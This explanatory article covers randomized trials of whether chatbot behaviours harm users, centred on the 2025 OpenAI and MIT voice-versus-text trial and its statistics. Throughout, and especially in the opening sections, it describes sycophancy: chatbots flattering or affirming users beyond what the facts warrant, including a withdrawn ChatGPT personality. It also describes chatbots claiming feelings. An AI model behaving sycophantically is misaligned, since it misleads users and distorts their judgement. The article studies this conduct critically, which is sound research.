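# Randomized experiments on which chatbot behaviours harm users

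## What a randomized chatbot trial measures

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text. People use them for work, study, company and personal advice. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether some chatbot behaviours harm users, using randomized controlled trials, a method borrowed from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each one to a version of a chatbot or to no chatbot, and later compare how the groups are doing. Each group is called an arm of the trial.

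Randomized chatbot trials depend on being able to adjust a chatbot's manner. The same model can flatter or argue, depending on how its maker trains it and what standing instructions it receives. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default personality and reversed the change the following week. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's public account, describes the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term user feedback. Users can make smaller adjustments themselves. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains how to turn the chatbot's warmth up or down without changing its capabilities.

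### Sycophancy, human-like design and anthropomorphism

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's wedding over a quarrel about the seating plan, and asks whether she was right. A sycophantic chatbot would reply that she set a healthy boundary and should be proud of it. A less sycophantic one would acknowledge that the quarrel hurt and then ask how her sister saw the day.

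Two trials of "sycophancy" may have tested rather different things, because researchers use the word differently. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user. In the paper's example, a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the chatbot assures him that he did what was right for him, which is what he hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work on agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a conflict, supporting a user's political views, and failing to question how a user frames a problem.

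Human-like design covers features that make a chatbot resemble a person, such as an expressive voice or claims of feeling. If a user asks how its day went, a chatbot with this design may reply that the day was long and it kept wondering about her job interview. A plain version would reply that it is a program, doesn't have days, and can help her prepare for the next interview.

Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to the chatbot. If the same user writes back that she is sorry to have kept it worrying, she is anthropomorphizing. Experimenters can set the design, but they can only measure the anthropomorphism, usually with a questionnaire, and the design doesn't fully determine it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk for about four minutes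 with a chatbot instructed not to pretend to be human. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious. In a second study, with 2,400 people, they made the chatbot more humanlike. Users rated it as more humanlike but not more conscious, and their trust did not rise consistently. Researchers therefore have to measure harm rather than infer it from the design alone.

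### The harms, and who reports them

Trials mostly measure loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, reduced contact with other people, and distorted judgement. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The trial used standard questionnaires to score loneliness from 1 to 4, contact with family and friends from 0 to 5, and dependence from 1 to 5. The dependence scale covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, while a separate scale covers compulsive use with bad consequences. All of these measures are self-reported.

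The usual measures of judgement are also self-reports. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, then rate on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. The willingness rating measures intention and doesn't show whether anyone later apologized.

Most of what researchers observe directly is chatbot use. Fang and colleagues estimated how many minutes each person spent chatting per day. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues analysed chat logs and also had participants play a trust game with real incentives, a rare direct observation of behaviour other than chatbot use. But time spent chatting is a poor measure of harm, since someone may spend an hour a day practising Spanish verbs without being harmed.

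Relying on self-report matters more for some outcomes than others. Loneliness is a feeling, so the person who has it is the best source. But people can misremember how much contact they had with friends, and a diary or phone records might differ from their questionnaire answers.

### Why a comparison of users with non-users misleads

Surveying people who already use chatbots and people who do not would be much cheaper than a randomized trial, but it could make chatbots look harmful when they are not. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. For reasons unconnected with software, 200 of them are lonely and score 3.0 on the four-point scale, while the other 800 score 2.0. Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, have no effect on loneliness in this example. Lonely people are still more likely to want one, so 120 of the 200 sign up, compared with 80 of the 800. A survey of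 the town would find an average score of 2.6 among users and 2.1 among non-users, a half-point gap that exists only because lonely people were more likely to sign up.

Loneliness beforehand is a confounder in this town because it influences both exposure and outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. Confounding can even reverse the direction of a comparison. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives real data on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it on 77% of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, and only 24% of those with small stones.

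Analysts who have measured the confounder can compare like with like, as with the stones, but they can't do this for confounders that nobody recorded. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and followed them up about a year later. It links sustained companionship use to lower well-being through less time with other people. Surveying people twice helps because the analyst can allow for how they felt at the first survey. But about half of these users had already been on the platform for more than a year by then, so the first survey didn't measure how they felt before they started using it. And a man whose marriage ends between the two surveys may chat more, see fewer friends and feel worse without the chatbot having caused any of it.

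Better records do not solve this problem. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, tracked heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over time and found a small group whose conversations contained more and more emotional cues. They could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in the users' lives explained the trend. Causation may also run both ways. Fang and colleagues note that earlier research on the internet found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic use.

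### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Statisticians state the problem in notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. For each person, let Y(1) be her loneliness score after a month with the chatbot, and Y(0) her score after the same month without it. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between these two potential outcomes, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she can't spend the same month both with and without the chatbot.

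Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in the outcome if everyone received one version rather than the other:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the mean over the population. The same notation also works for comparing two chatbots, where Y(1) is the score under a flattering version and Y(0) is the score under a neutral one.

Now let D equal 1 for people who in fact use the chatbot and 0 for people who do not. A survey yields the difference between the two observed means, and a little algebra splits that difference in two:

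E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The term before the plus sign is the chatbot's real effect on its users. The term in braces is selection bias, the amount by which users and non-users would have differed if no chatbot had existed. In the invented town, the real effect is 0 and the selection bias is 0.5.

Random assignment removes the term in braces. If a coin flip determines D, then D is unrelated to anyone's potential outcomes, so E[Y(0) | D = 1] and E[Y(0) | D = 0] both equal E[Y(0)]. The same holds for Y(1), so the difference in means equals the average treatment effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, presents this result as a theorem. In the town, a coin flip would put about 100 lonely people and 400 others in each arm. Both arms would average 2.2, and the false half-point gap would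 disappear.

Random assignment makes the arms only roughly alike, since a coin may well put 110 lonely people in one arm and 90 in the other. With 500 people per arm and a standard deviation of 0.8 points (Fang and colleagues found 0.77 for loneliness at the start of their trial), the measured difference would fall within roughly 0.1 points of the true difference in 95% of trials if chance were the only source of error. Researchers report a confidence interval around each estimate to show this uncertainty.

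A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how much random assignment matters. An imaginary treatment lowers patients' outcomes by about half a unit on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's potential outcomes, treats only those it will not harm, and the treated patients end up 2.17 units ahead of the untreated ones. When a doctor instead decides by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. People who keep using a chatbot because it suits them resemble the perfect doctor's patients, so a survey of them could make a product that is harmful on average look beneficial.

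The argument requires two further assumptions. The first is that one person's outcome does not depend on which arm another person is in. If a chatbot leads someone to stop phoning a friend who is in the comparison arm, the friend grows lonelier too and the trial understates the harm. The second is that the treatment is well defined. In the same textbook's example, "lowering body mass index" could mean diet, exercise or surgery, which have quite different effects on health. "Making the chatbot sycophantic" could likewise mean several changes with different effects.

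### Three questions and the comparisons they need

Someone who asks whether chatbots are harmful may be asking any of three questions: does using one harm people at all, does one version harm them more than another, or which component of the worse version causes the extra harm? Each question needs a different comparison arm, which is the group against which researchers measure the effect.

A trial needs an arm with no chatbot to show whether chatbot use itself is harmful. Fang and colleagues had no such arm. Loneliness fell slightly over their four weeks, but they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop. Ibrahim and colleagues included an arm whose members only filled in surveys at the beginning and end. The other participants regularly wrote about personal dilemmas for three weeks, so a difference between the groups could come from the chatbot or from the writing.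 Adding an arm that kept a diary would help separate the two effects.

A trial that tests whether one version of a chatbot is worse than another needs to include both, and the choice of comparison can strongly affect the result. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarizes experiments by Rathje and colleagues on political attitudes. Compared with the control condition, a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. A direct comparison of the two chatbots gives a gap of almost five points, but nearly half of it comes from the disagreeable chatbot making attitudes less extreme. Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral chatbot as their main comparison for this reason. A company or regulator may care more about a comparison with the default product, but defaults change, as ChatGPT's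 did in April 2025, so a result against last year's default may no longer hold. Comparing versions also does not show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. For example, a flattering chatbot might leave people lonelier than a neutral one, while both leave them less lonely than no chatbot would.

To find which component of a chatbot's behaviour is responsible for an effect, researchers need arms that differ only in that component. Rathje and colleagues tried this in their third experiment, where only some of the chatbots supplied facts. The sycophantic chatbot produced more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but the researchers found no difference when neither did. Iyer reports that they concluded one-sided facts caused most of the harm, which is surprising if one thinks of sycophancy as flattery. The conclusion is plausible, but testing it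 directly requires comparing the two gaps with each other, because a gap too small to detect may not be zero.

Researchers usually study such questions with a factorial design, which varies two or more features independently so that every combination occurs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's presentation (a name, emojis, varying reply speed) and its sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). Presentation alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.20 points and sociability alone by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. An experiment with only the plainest and the most human-like chatbots could not have shown this.

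### Conventions for analysing a trial

An intention-to-treat analysis compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. Leaving out people who quit using a chatbot reintroduces selection bias, because those who quit out of boredom or distress are not a random sample. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84.3% of participants with a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and the analysis kept the rest by using a statistical method for missing data.

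Researchers preregister a trial by recording their questions, outcomes and planned analyses before they collect the data. This stops them from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the most striking one. A preregistered plan can also mark some measures as exploratory, and those deserve less weight than the main ones.

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, so it can be used to compare effects measured on different scales. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with a decision-support program. Changing the program's writing from machine-like to human-like, while keeping the same human name and photograph, raised anthropomorphism by a d of 0.41. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect half that size on an exploratory measure, satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which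 averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic arm and 5.70 in the neutral arm. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic arm would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral arm about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

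## The 2025 OpenAI and MIT trial of voice and text chatbots

OpenAI and MIT's trial varied both how people communicated with ChatGPT and what they talked about. Fang and colleagues crossed three modalities (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (open-ended, personal and non-personal), making nine arms. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial alongside an analysis of OpenAI's usage data, report an average of 109 people per arm, with 99 in the smallest. The researchers gave everyone a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who completed the study received $100.

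### The nine arms

Participants in the text arms used ordinary ChatGPT without its voice function, while those in the voice arms used Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model takes in speech and answers in speech. The two voice versions differed only in a few sentences of the system prompt, the instructions, usually hidden from users, that a model receives before a conversation. For the engaging voice, the researchers told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. For the neutral voice, they told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep its tone neutral whatever the user's emotional state. These instructions affect what the model says as well as how it sounds, and the text arms received neither set, so the voice and text arms differed in more than the use of speech.

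Participants in the personal and non-personal arms received a new opening prompt every day. A personal prompt might ask the chatbot to help the user reflect on what they were most grateful for, while a non-personal one might ask for a three-day itinerary in Paris. People in the open-ended arms chose their own subjects. The topics were only loosely separated, because the non-personal list included whether to confront a noisy neighbour and how to decline an invitation politely, and everyone could change the subject after the opening prompt.

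The researchers recruited adults in the United States through CloudResearch, an online platform for finding study volunteers. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 981 met the completion criteria and entered the analysis, so the final groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. Their average age was just under 40. Almost 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and about 71% had never used a companion chatbot.

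The researchers preregistered two questions: whether users of the engaging voice would differ from users of text and of the neutral voice, and whether people with personal tasks would differ from people with non-personal and open-ended tasks. They did not predict the direction of any difference. Each question involves two comparisons on four outcomes, for a total of 16 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of these would be significant by chance alone.

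### The four scales

The loneliness score averages eight answers, each from 1 (never) to 4 (often), to statements such as "I lack companionship". The score for contact with other people averages six answers, each from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine people or more). Only two of the six questions are about how many relatives and friends the person had seen or heard from in the past week. The other four are about how many people the person could confide in or call on for help, which is unlikely to change much in a month. Someone who skipped a few evenings out could therefore get almost the same score as before.

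The dependence score averages answers to five statements, each on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the statements is that the user feels an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot distances itself. The problematic-use score averages eleven answers on the same scale, on topics such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down. Both scores started near the bottom of the scale, at 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, so they had much more room to worsen than to improve.

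Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact before participants started chatting, but first measured dependence and problematic use a week later. People can't report depending on a chatbot they haven't used, but this timing means the "initial" score may already contain some of the effect. If the engaging voice raised dependence in the first few days and then held it steady, adjusting for the week-one score would largely remove that rise from the estimated effect.

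### How long people chatted

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that participants chatted for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. Participants using text averaged 4.35 minutes, those using the neutral voice 5.56 and those using the engaging voice 6.16. People who chose their own subjects averaged 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for those given personal prompts and 4.92 for those given non-personal ones.

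The gap between text and voice comes partly from how the researchers estimated time. They counted the time between a user's messages if the next one came within a minute, and 15 seconds if it took longer. Phang and colleagues checked this rule against the length of voice recordings and found that it tends to underestimate time. They expected the problem to be worse for typing. Someone who spends three minutes typing a long question would add only 15 seconds to their total, whereas someone speaking would probably break the same question into several short turns.

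The comparison between the two voices is more trustworthy, because the same rule applies to people who were mostly speaking. People chatted for about 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. A few sentences in a system prompt caused this difference, but the difference alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

### Whether the versions behaved differently

A manipulation check measures whether the arms of a trial differed in the intended behaviour. The researchers in this trial relied mainly on classifiers, here language models that read a message and answer a question about it, such as whether it shows empathy. The two prompts produced noticeably different chatbots. In the March 2025 version, the engaging voice gave empathetic responses in 43% of its messages and the neutral voice in 29%. Software that detects emotion in speech also rated the engaging voice as happier.

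The text chatbot was empathetic in 47% of its messages, slightly more often than the engaging voice. It also validated users' feelings more often (15% of messages, against 11% for the engaging voice and 9% for the neutral one). Only 3% of its messages ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 14% for the engaging voice, possibly because a spoken chatbot can cut people off before they finish a thought. The three modalities therefore can't be ranked from least to most human-like, since the text chatbot had the warmest wording but no voice.

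People in the text arms disclosed more about themselves than people in the voice arms. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, especially in public places. People who used the engaging voice disclosed more personal information and thoughts than those who used the neutral voice, but they did not disclose more feelings.

### The March 2025 results

The main analysis in the March 2025 version is a regression that predicts each participant's score at week four from their trial arm, initial score, age, gender and average daily chatting time. The table gives the resulting differences in points on each scale. A negative difference means a better outcome, except in the row for contact.

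| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Personal against open-ended topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.032 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | −0.058 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | −0.030 |

Voice users had slightly better outcomes than text users. Fang and colleagues reported that all the differences in loneliness, dependence and problematic use in this table were statistically significant, and that none of the differences in contact were. Even the largest difference is small. A difference of 0.114 in dependence is equivalent to a little over half of the people in the engaging-voice arms giving one of their five answers a single point lower. A difference of 0.04 in loneliness is equivalent to about a third of people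 moving one of their eight answers by one step, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely".

Adjusting for chatting time makes the advantage of voice over text look larger. Participants in the voice arms chatted for longer, and longer chatting was associated with worse scores, so the regression compares their scores with the worse ones expected for that much chatting. This adjustment can mislead because voice may itself have caused the longer chatting.

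Chatting time had the most consistent association with the outcomes. With each additional standard deviation of daily chatting time, loneliness was 0.034 points higher, social contact 0.054 lower, dependence 0.106 higher and problematic use 0.040 higher. But participants chose how long to chat, so random assignment does not show that longer use caused these differences. A second regression suggested that the advantage of voice faded with heavier use. Among people who chatted more, the neutral voice in particular was associated with less social contact and more problematic use than text.

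The p-values in this analysis are probably too small. The main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, a figure that should be slightly lower than the number of observations. Multiplying 981 people by five surveys gives 4,905, and subtracting the nine coefficients in the model gives exactly 4,896. This suggests that the calculation counted each person five times, although Fang and colleagues do not state that it did. The standard errors point the same way. With a residual standard deviation of 0.566 for dependence and about 327 people per modality, the standard error of a difference between two modalities should be about

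0.566 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.044

The table has 0.020, which is the answer one gets with five times as many people.

Counting each person five times adds no information but makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. With corrected errors, dependence (p ≈ 0.01) and problematic use (p ≈ 0.04) would still be significantly lower with the engaging voice than with text. None of the other differences in the table above would be significant, including those for loneliness. The regression also compared non-personal with open-ended topics on each of the four outcomes and found no significant differences. That leaves two significant results out of 16 comparisons, which is not much more than chance would produce.

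Another analysis in the March 2025 version, which used everyone's weekly scores instead of only the final ones, had similar results. It found no significant effect of either of the two voices, or of any topic, on any of the four outcomes. The estimated effect of the engaging voice on dependence was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.03.

### The revised abstract

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later revised the paper and retitled it *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. In the new abstract, they report that they detected no significant effect of any experimental condition. Only the March 2025 version reports small benefits of voice and small effects of personal conversation on loneliness and dependence.

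The revised abstract keeps the findings that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever arm they were in, and that the arms produced different conversations. So the chatbots behaved differently, but four weeks of exposure to the difference did not measurably change people's scores.

Phang and colleagues' results show how hard it is to interpret the link with heavy use. People who had less social contact at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and heavier use went with a decline in contact (−0.22). Yet the participants who started with the least contact gained some on average, rather than losing the most as these two correlations might suggest. This is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of anyone with an unusually low first score to get a more ordinary one the next time.

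Random assignment can show whether some versions turn more people into heavy users. Phang and colleagues found that the top tenth of users were most often in the arm with the engaging voice and no set topic. That fits the longer average chatting time in the engaging-voice and open-ended arms, but it does not show that heavy use harmed those people.

### What the null result rules out

A trial can miss an effect because the effect is absent or because the trial is too small to see it. Researchers distinguish the two by calculating the smallest true difference that the trial would be likely to detect. For two arms of n people each, the formula in units of Cohen's d is

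smallest detectable d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true difference were this large, four out of five such trials would find a significant result. With 981 people divided among three modalities, n is about 327, and the formula gives 0.22. This is about as large as the effect on satisfaction with real-world interactions in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

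Adjusting for people's initial scores allows a trial to detect smaller differences. Most of the variation in loneliness at week four had nothing to do with the chatbot, because people who were lonely at the start were usually still lonely at the end. An analyst can use the initial scores to predict and remove this variation, which makes a difference between arms easier to detect. If the initial score and the other adjustment variables explain a share R² of the variance, the smallest detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − R²).

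In the March 2025 version, the regression explained 74.9% of the variance in final loneliness. The square root of the remaining 25.1% is 0.50, so the smallest detectable d falls by half, from 0.22 to 0.11. The regression explained only 50.7% of the variance in dependence, so the smallest detectable d for that outcome is 0.15. On the original scales, the trial could reliably detect differences as small as about 0.09 points in loneliness, 0.11 in contact, 0.12 in dependence and 0.05 in problematic use. Every difference between voice and text in the March 2025 table is below the threshold for its outcome.

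The null result also limits how large the true difference can be. An estimate that is not significant lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and its 95% confidence interval extends at most another 1.96 standard errors beyond that. If the revised analysis is about as precise as these calculations suggest, the intervals exclude average differences between two modalities of more than about 0.12 points in loneliness and 0.17 points in dependence. A 0.12-point difference in loneliness is roughly what would result if every user changed one of their eight answers by one step. The trial is therefore good evidence that talking to an engaging voice for a few minutes a day does not make the average user much lonelier within a month than typing does.

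The trial provides much weaker evidence about combinations of features, such as an engaging voice in personal conversations, which might interest readers worried about companion apps. Only about 109 people were in that arm. Comparing them with the roughly 109 who typed about personal matters gives a smallest detectable d of 0.38, which adjustment would reduce to about 0.19 for loneliness and 0.27 for dependence. An effect of ordinary size could easily go undetected in this comparison.

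People in the voice arms could also type, because the researchers had no technical way to prevent it. Phang and colleagues required voice users to have at least ten conversations by voice, so someone could have typed on many of the 28 days and still counted as a voice user. In a later paper on the same participants, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that the researchers excluded 29 people for typing when they should have been speaking. Any remaining typing made the voice arms more like the text arms, which would have reduced the measured differences between them.

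The trial also cannot detect an effect common to all nine arms, because it had no arm without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would add one if they ran the trial again. In the March 2025 version, loneliness and social contact both fell by about 0.02 points a week across the whole sample, but the trial cannot show why.

### Emotional cues on the live platform

In OpenAI's companion analysis to the trial, Phang and colleagues ran 25 classifiers on 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. The classifiers flagged emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort, a user calling the chatbot a friend, or the chatbot addressing someone by a pet name. Most of these cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

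The researchers had hypothesised that real-time speech would encourage emotional use more than typing would, but one detail in the platform data fits poorly with this. ChatGPT had two voice modes at the time. The older one transcribed the user's speech, had a text model write a reply and then read the reply aloud, while the newer one handled speech directly. If a responsive voice drew out emotion, the newer mode should have produced more emotional cues, but the older mode produced slightly more. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have been used to the newer mode, which OpenAI had only recently introduced.

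The trial tested the idea by assigning users to voice or text instead of letting them choose, and the large gap seen on the platform disappeared. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that conversations in the voice arms contained more emotional cues than those in the text arms. In the chatbot's own messages, cues were more common in text than in either voice. They conclude that people seeking emotional contact tend to choose voice, which would produce a gap on the platform even if voice itself had no effect.

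This is the same selection bias that made companion chatbots look harmful in the invented town, and it can arise within one person as well as between people. Suppose a woman types a request for a spreadsheet formula at work, then talks aloud to ChatGPT about her divorce in the evening. She adds one unemotional text conversation and one emotional voice conversation to the data, even if using voice didn't change what she wanted to discuss.

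The trial does not prove that selection explains the entire gap. Most participants were new to voice mode, two-thirds had a set topic for each day, and neither voice had ChatGPT's default personality. The version of the chatbot also seems to have influenced what people discussed. Among those free to choose their topics, users of the engaging voice were more likely to make small talk. Still, if voice caused most of a gap as large as 3 to 10 times, some of it should have been visible among the several hundred people whom the researchers assigned to speak.

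A second part of the platform analysis helps explain why the trial's averages changed so little. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. For most kinds of emotional cue, most of these users showed them rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. A trial that recruits from the general population will include few such people, so its averages mostly reflect everyone else.

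### A shift in preference towards AI

Besides the four main scales, the researchers asked participants at the beginning and end of the trial whom they would choose to talk to in seven situations, one of which was venting or talking about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference, and people could choose more than one. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues published an analysis of the 981 participants' answers.

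Over the 28 days, the share of participants who would choose AI for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended on the conversation topic. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal arms and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended arms, but changed little in the non-personal arms, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The share choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points in the personal arms, 5.4 in the open-ended arms and 1.5 in the non-personal arms.

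Shi and colleagues then compared the final answers across topics, adjusting for people's initial preference for AI and the modality they had used. The odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal arms as in the non-personal arms (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended arms. These effects are much larger than any effect on the four main scales, and they would remain significant after a correction for the seven situations in the questionnaire. However, the preregistration does not list this preference among the trial's key outcomes.

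The topic arms already differed at the start of the trial, when 31.6% of people in the personal arms would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal arms. With about 327 people per topic, chance would produce a spread this wide in fewer than one trial in 200. Dropout is a plausible cause, since people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit if that was their daily task. Adjusting for the initial answer solves only part of the problem, because the people who stayed in the personal arms may also have been more open to changing their minds in favour of AI. However, a group that starts unusually high by chance should drift back towards the average, and the personal group moved further away.

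Shi and colleagues conclude that the shift towards preferring AI occurs only when conversations turn personal. Their results for the open-ended arms make this less certain. Classifiers labelled 43.1% of conversations in the personal arms as emotional support and only 9.6% in the open-ended arms, but the preference for AI rose by almost as much in the open-ended arms. A few supportive conversations may be enough to change someone's preference. Or a month of discussing recipes, itineraries and recycling may have led people in the non-personal arms to think of ChatGPT as a tool, which limited an increase that would otherwise have occurred in every arm. An arm without a chatbot would help to decide between these explanations.

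The researchers also tested whether 13 behaviours within the conversations predicted a preference for AI. Twelve did, including the chatbot validating the user's feelings and the user sharing problems. This analysis does not identify which behaviour caused the shift, because users who are warming to the chatbot will tell it more about their problems, which gives it more feelings to validate. In this comparison, the researchers assigned only the topic, which was an instruction to the user rather than a setting of the chatbot.

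Two shorter experiments in the same paper support the idea that experience changes preference. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to text with either an AI or another participant for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People in these experiments answered immediately, so the effect might have faded within days. The 28-day trial measured preference over a longer period and did not limit the human option to strangers.

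Whether the shift counts as harm depends on whether people confide in a chatbot instead of their friends or tell it things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of topic on social contact, but a scale with only two questions about the past week could easily miss a few conversations that moved from a friend to a chatbot. Shi and colleagues recorded only stated preferences, not whom people turned to when they needed support.

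## Biases that random assignment does not remove

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike at the start, apart from chance differences. After that, some people chat more than others, some quit, and some work out what the researchers hope to find. Any of these can bias the results. Most often, the bias arises when an analyst sorts people by, or adjusts for, something that happened after the trial began.

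### Adjusting for time spent chatting

In their March 2025 analysis of the OpenAI and MIT trial, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long each person chatted. This can bias the comparison between voice and text, although it seems fair because voice users chatted for longer. In an invented trial that illustrates the problem, half the people in each arm are needy and score 3 on loneliness, and the other half score 2. The chatbot doesn't change anyone's score. Needy people chat for longer, and everyone chats for five minutes longer with voice than with text.

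| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Needy users | 10 minutes, loneliness 3 | 15 minutes, loneliness 3 |
| Other users | 5 minutes, loneliness 2 | 10 minutes, loneliness 2 |

Both arms average 2.5, so a simple comparison correctly shows that voice has no effect. But among people who chat for 10 minutes, the text users are the needy ones, who score 3, and the voice users are the others, who score 2. Comparing only these people would wrongly make voice look one point better.

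A regression that adjusts for minutes makes the same mistake with everyone's data. One equation fits all four groups exactly:

loneliness = 1 + 0.2 × minutes − 1 × voice

Here voice is 1 in the voice arm and 0 in the text arm. It would be wrong to conclude from the coefficients that each minute of chatting adds 0.2 points of loneliness or that voice removes one point. Neediness affects both chatting time and loneliness, so holding chatting time fixed leaves the two arms with different mixtures of needy and other people. This happens even if the analyst hasn't measured or thought of neediness.

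The equation also shows how to undo the adjustment. The simple difference between the arms equals the adjusted difference plus the slope times the gap in average minutes, which here is −1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0. When Fang and colleagues compared emotional dependence between the engaging-voice and text arms, the adjusted difference was −0.114, the slope was 0.106 per standard deviation of chatting time, and the gap in average time was 1.81 minutes. If the standard deviation was around 3 minutes, which is a guess, the simple difference would be roughly −0.05, and more than half of the apparent benefit would have come from the adjustment.

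Chatting time is a post-treatment variable because it is measured after assignment and the assigned version may have changed it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use a real experiment to show how adjusting for such a variable can distort the results. They asked about 1,200 people whether they would vote to keep a Colorado judge in office, and told half of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. They then adjusted for how far each person felt from the judge politically, which they had measured after the news about Trump. The estimated effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. Among people who felt close to her, the news seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

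That reversal came from comparing different kinds of people. The news made the judge look more conservative, so those who still felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it. Montgomery and colleagues point out that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Finding no significant difference between the arms in the post-treatment variable doesn't rule it out. They found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

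A chatbot trial can adjust for how much participants used chatbots in the month before it started, because assignment could not have affected that. Adjusting for how much they used the assigned chatbot can bias the comparison between groups, because the chatbot's behaviour may affect how much people use it.

### Why heavy use and harm may go together

In the March 2025 paper, participants chose how long to chat, so the link between daily use and loneliness is only a correlation, although the paper uses the word "impacts" in a heading about it. Within each arm of the invented trial, heavier users are also a point lonelier, even though chatting had no effect on them. Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, removes some of this bias, but not the part caused by events during the trial, such as losing a job, that make someone both lonelier and more inclined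 to chat.

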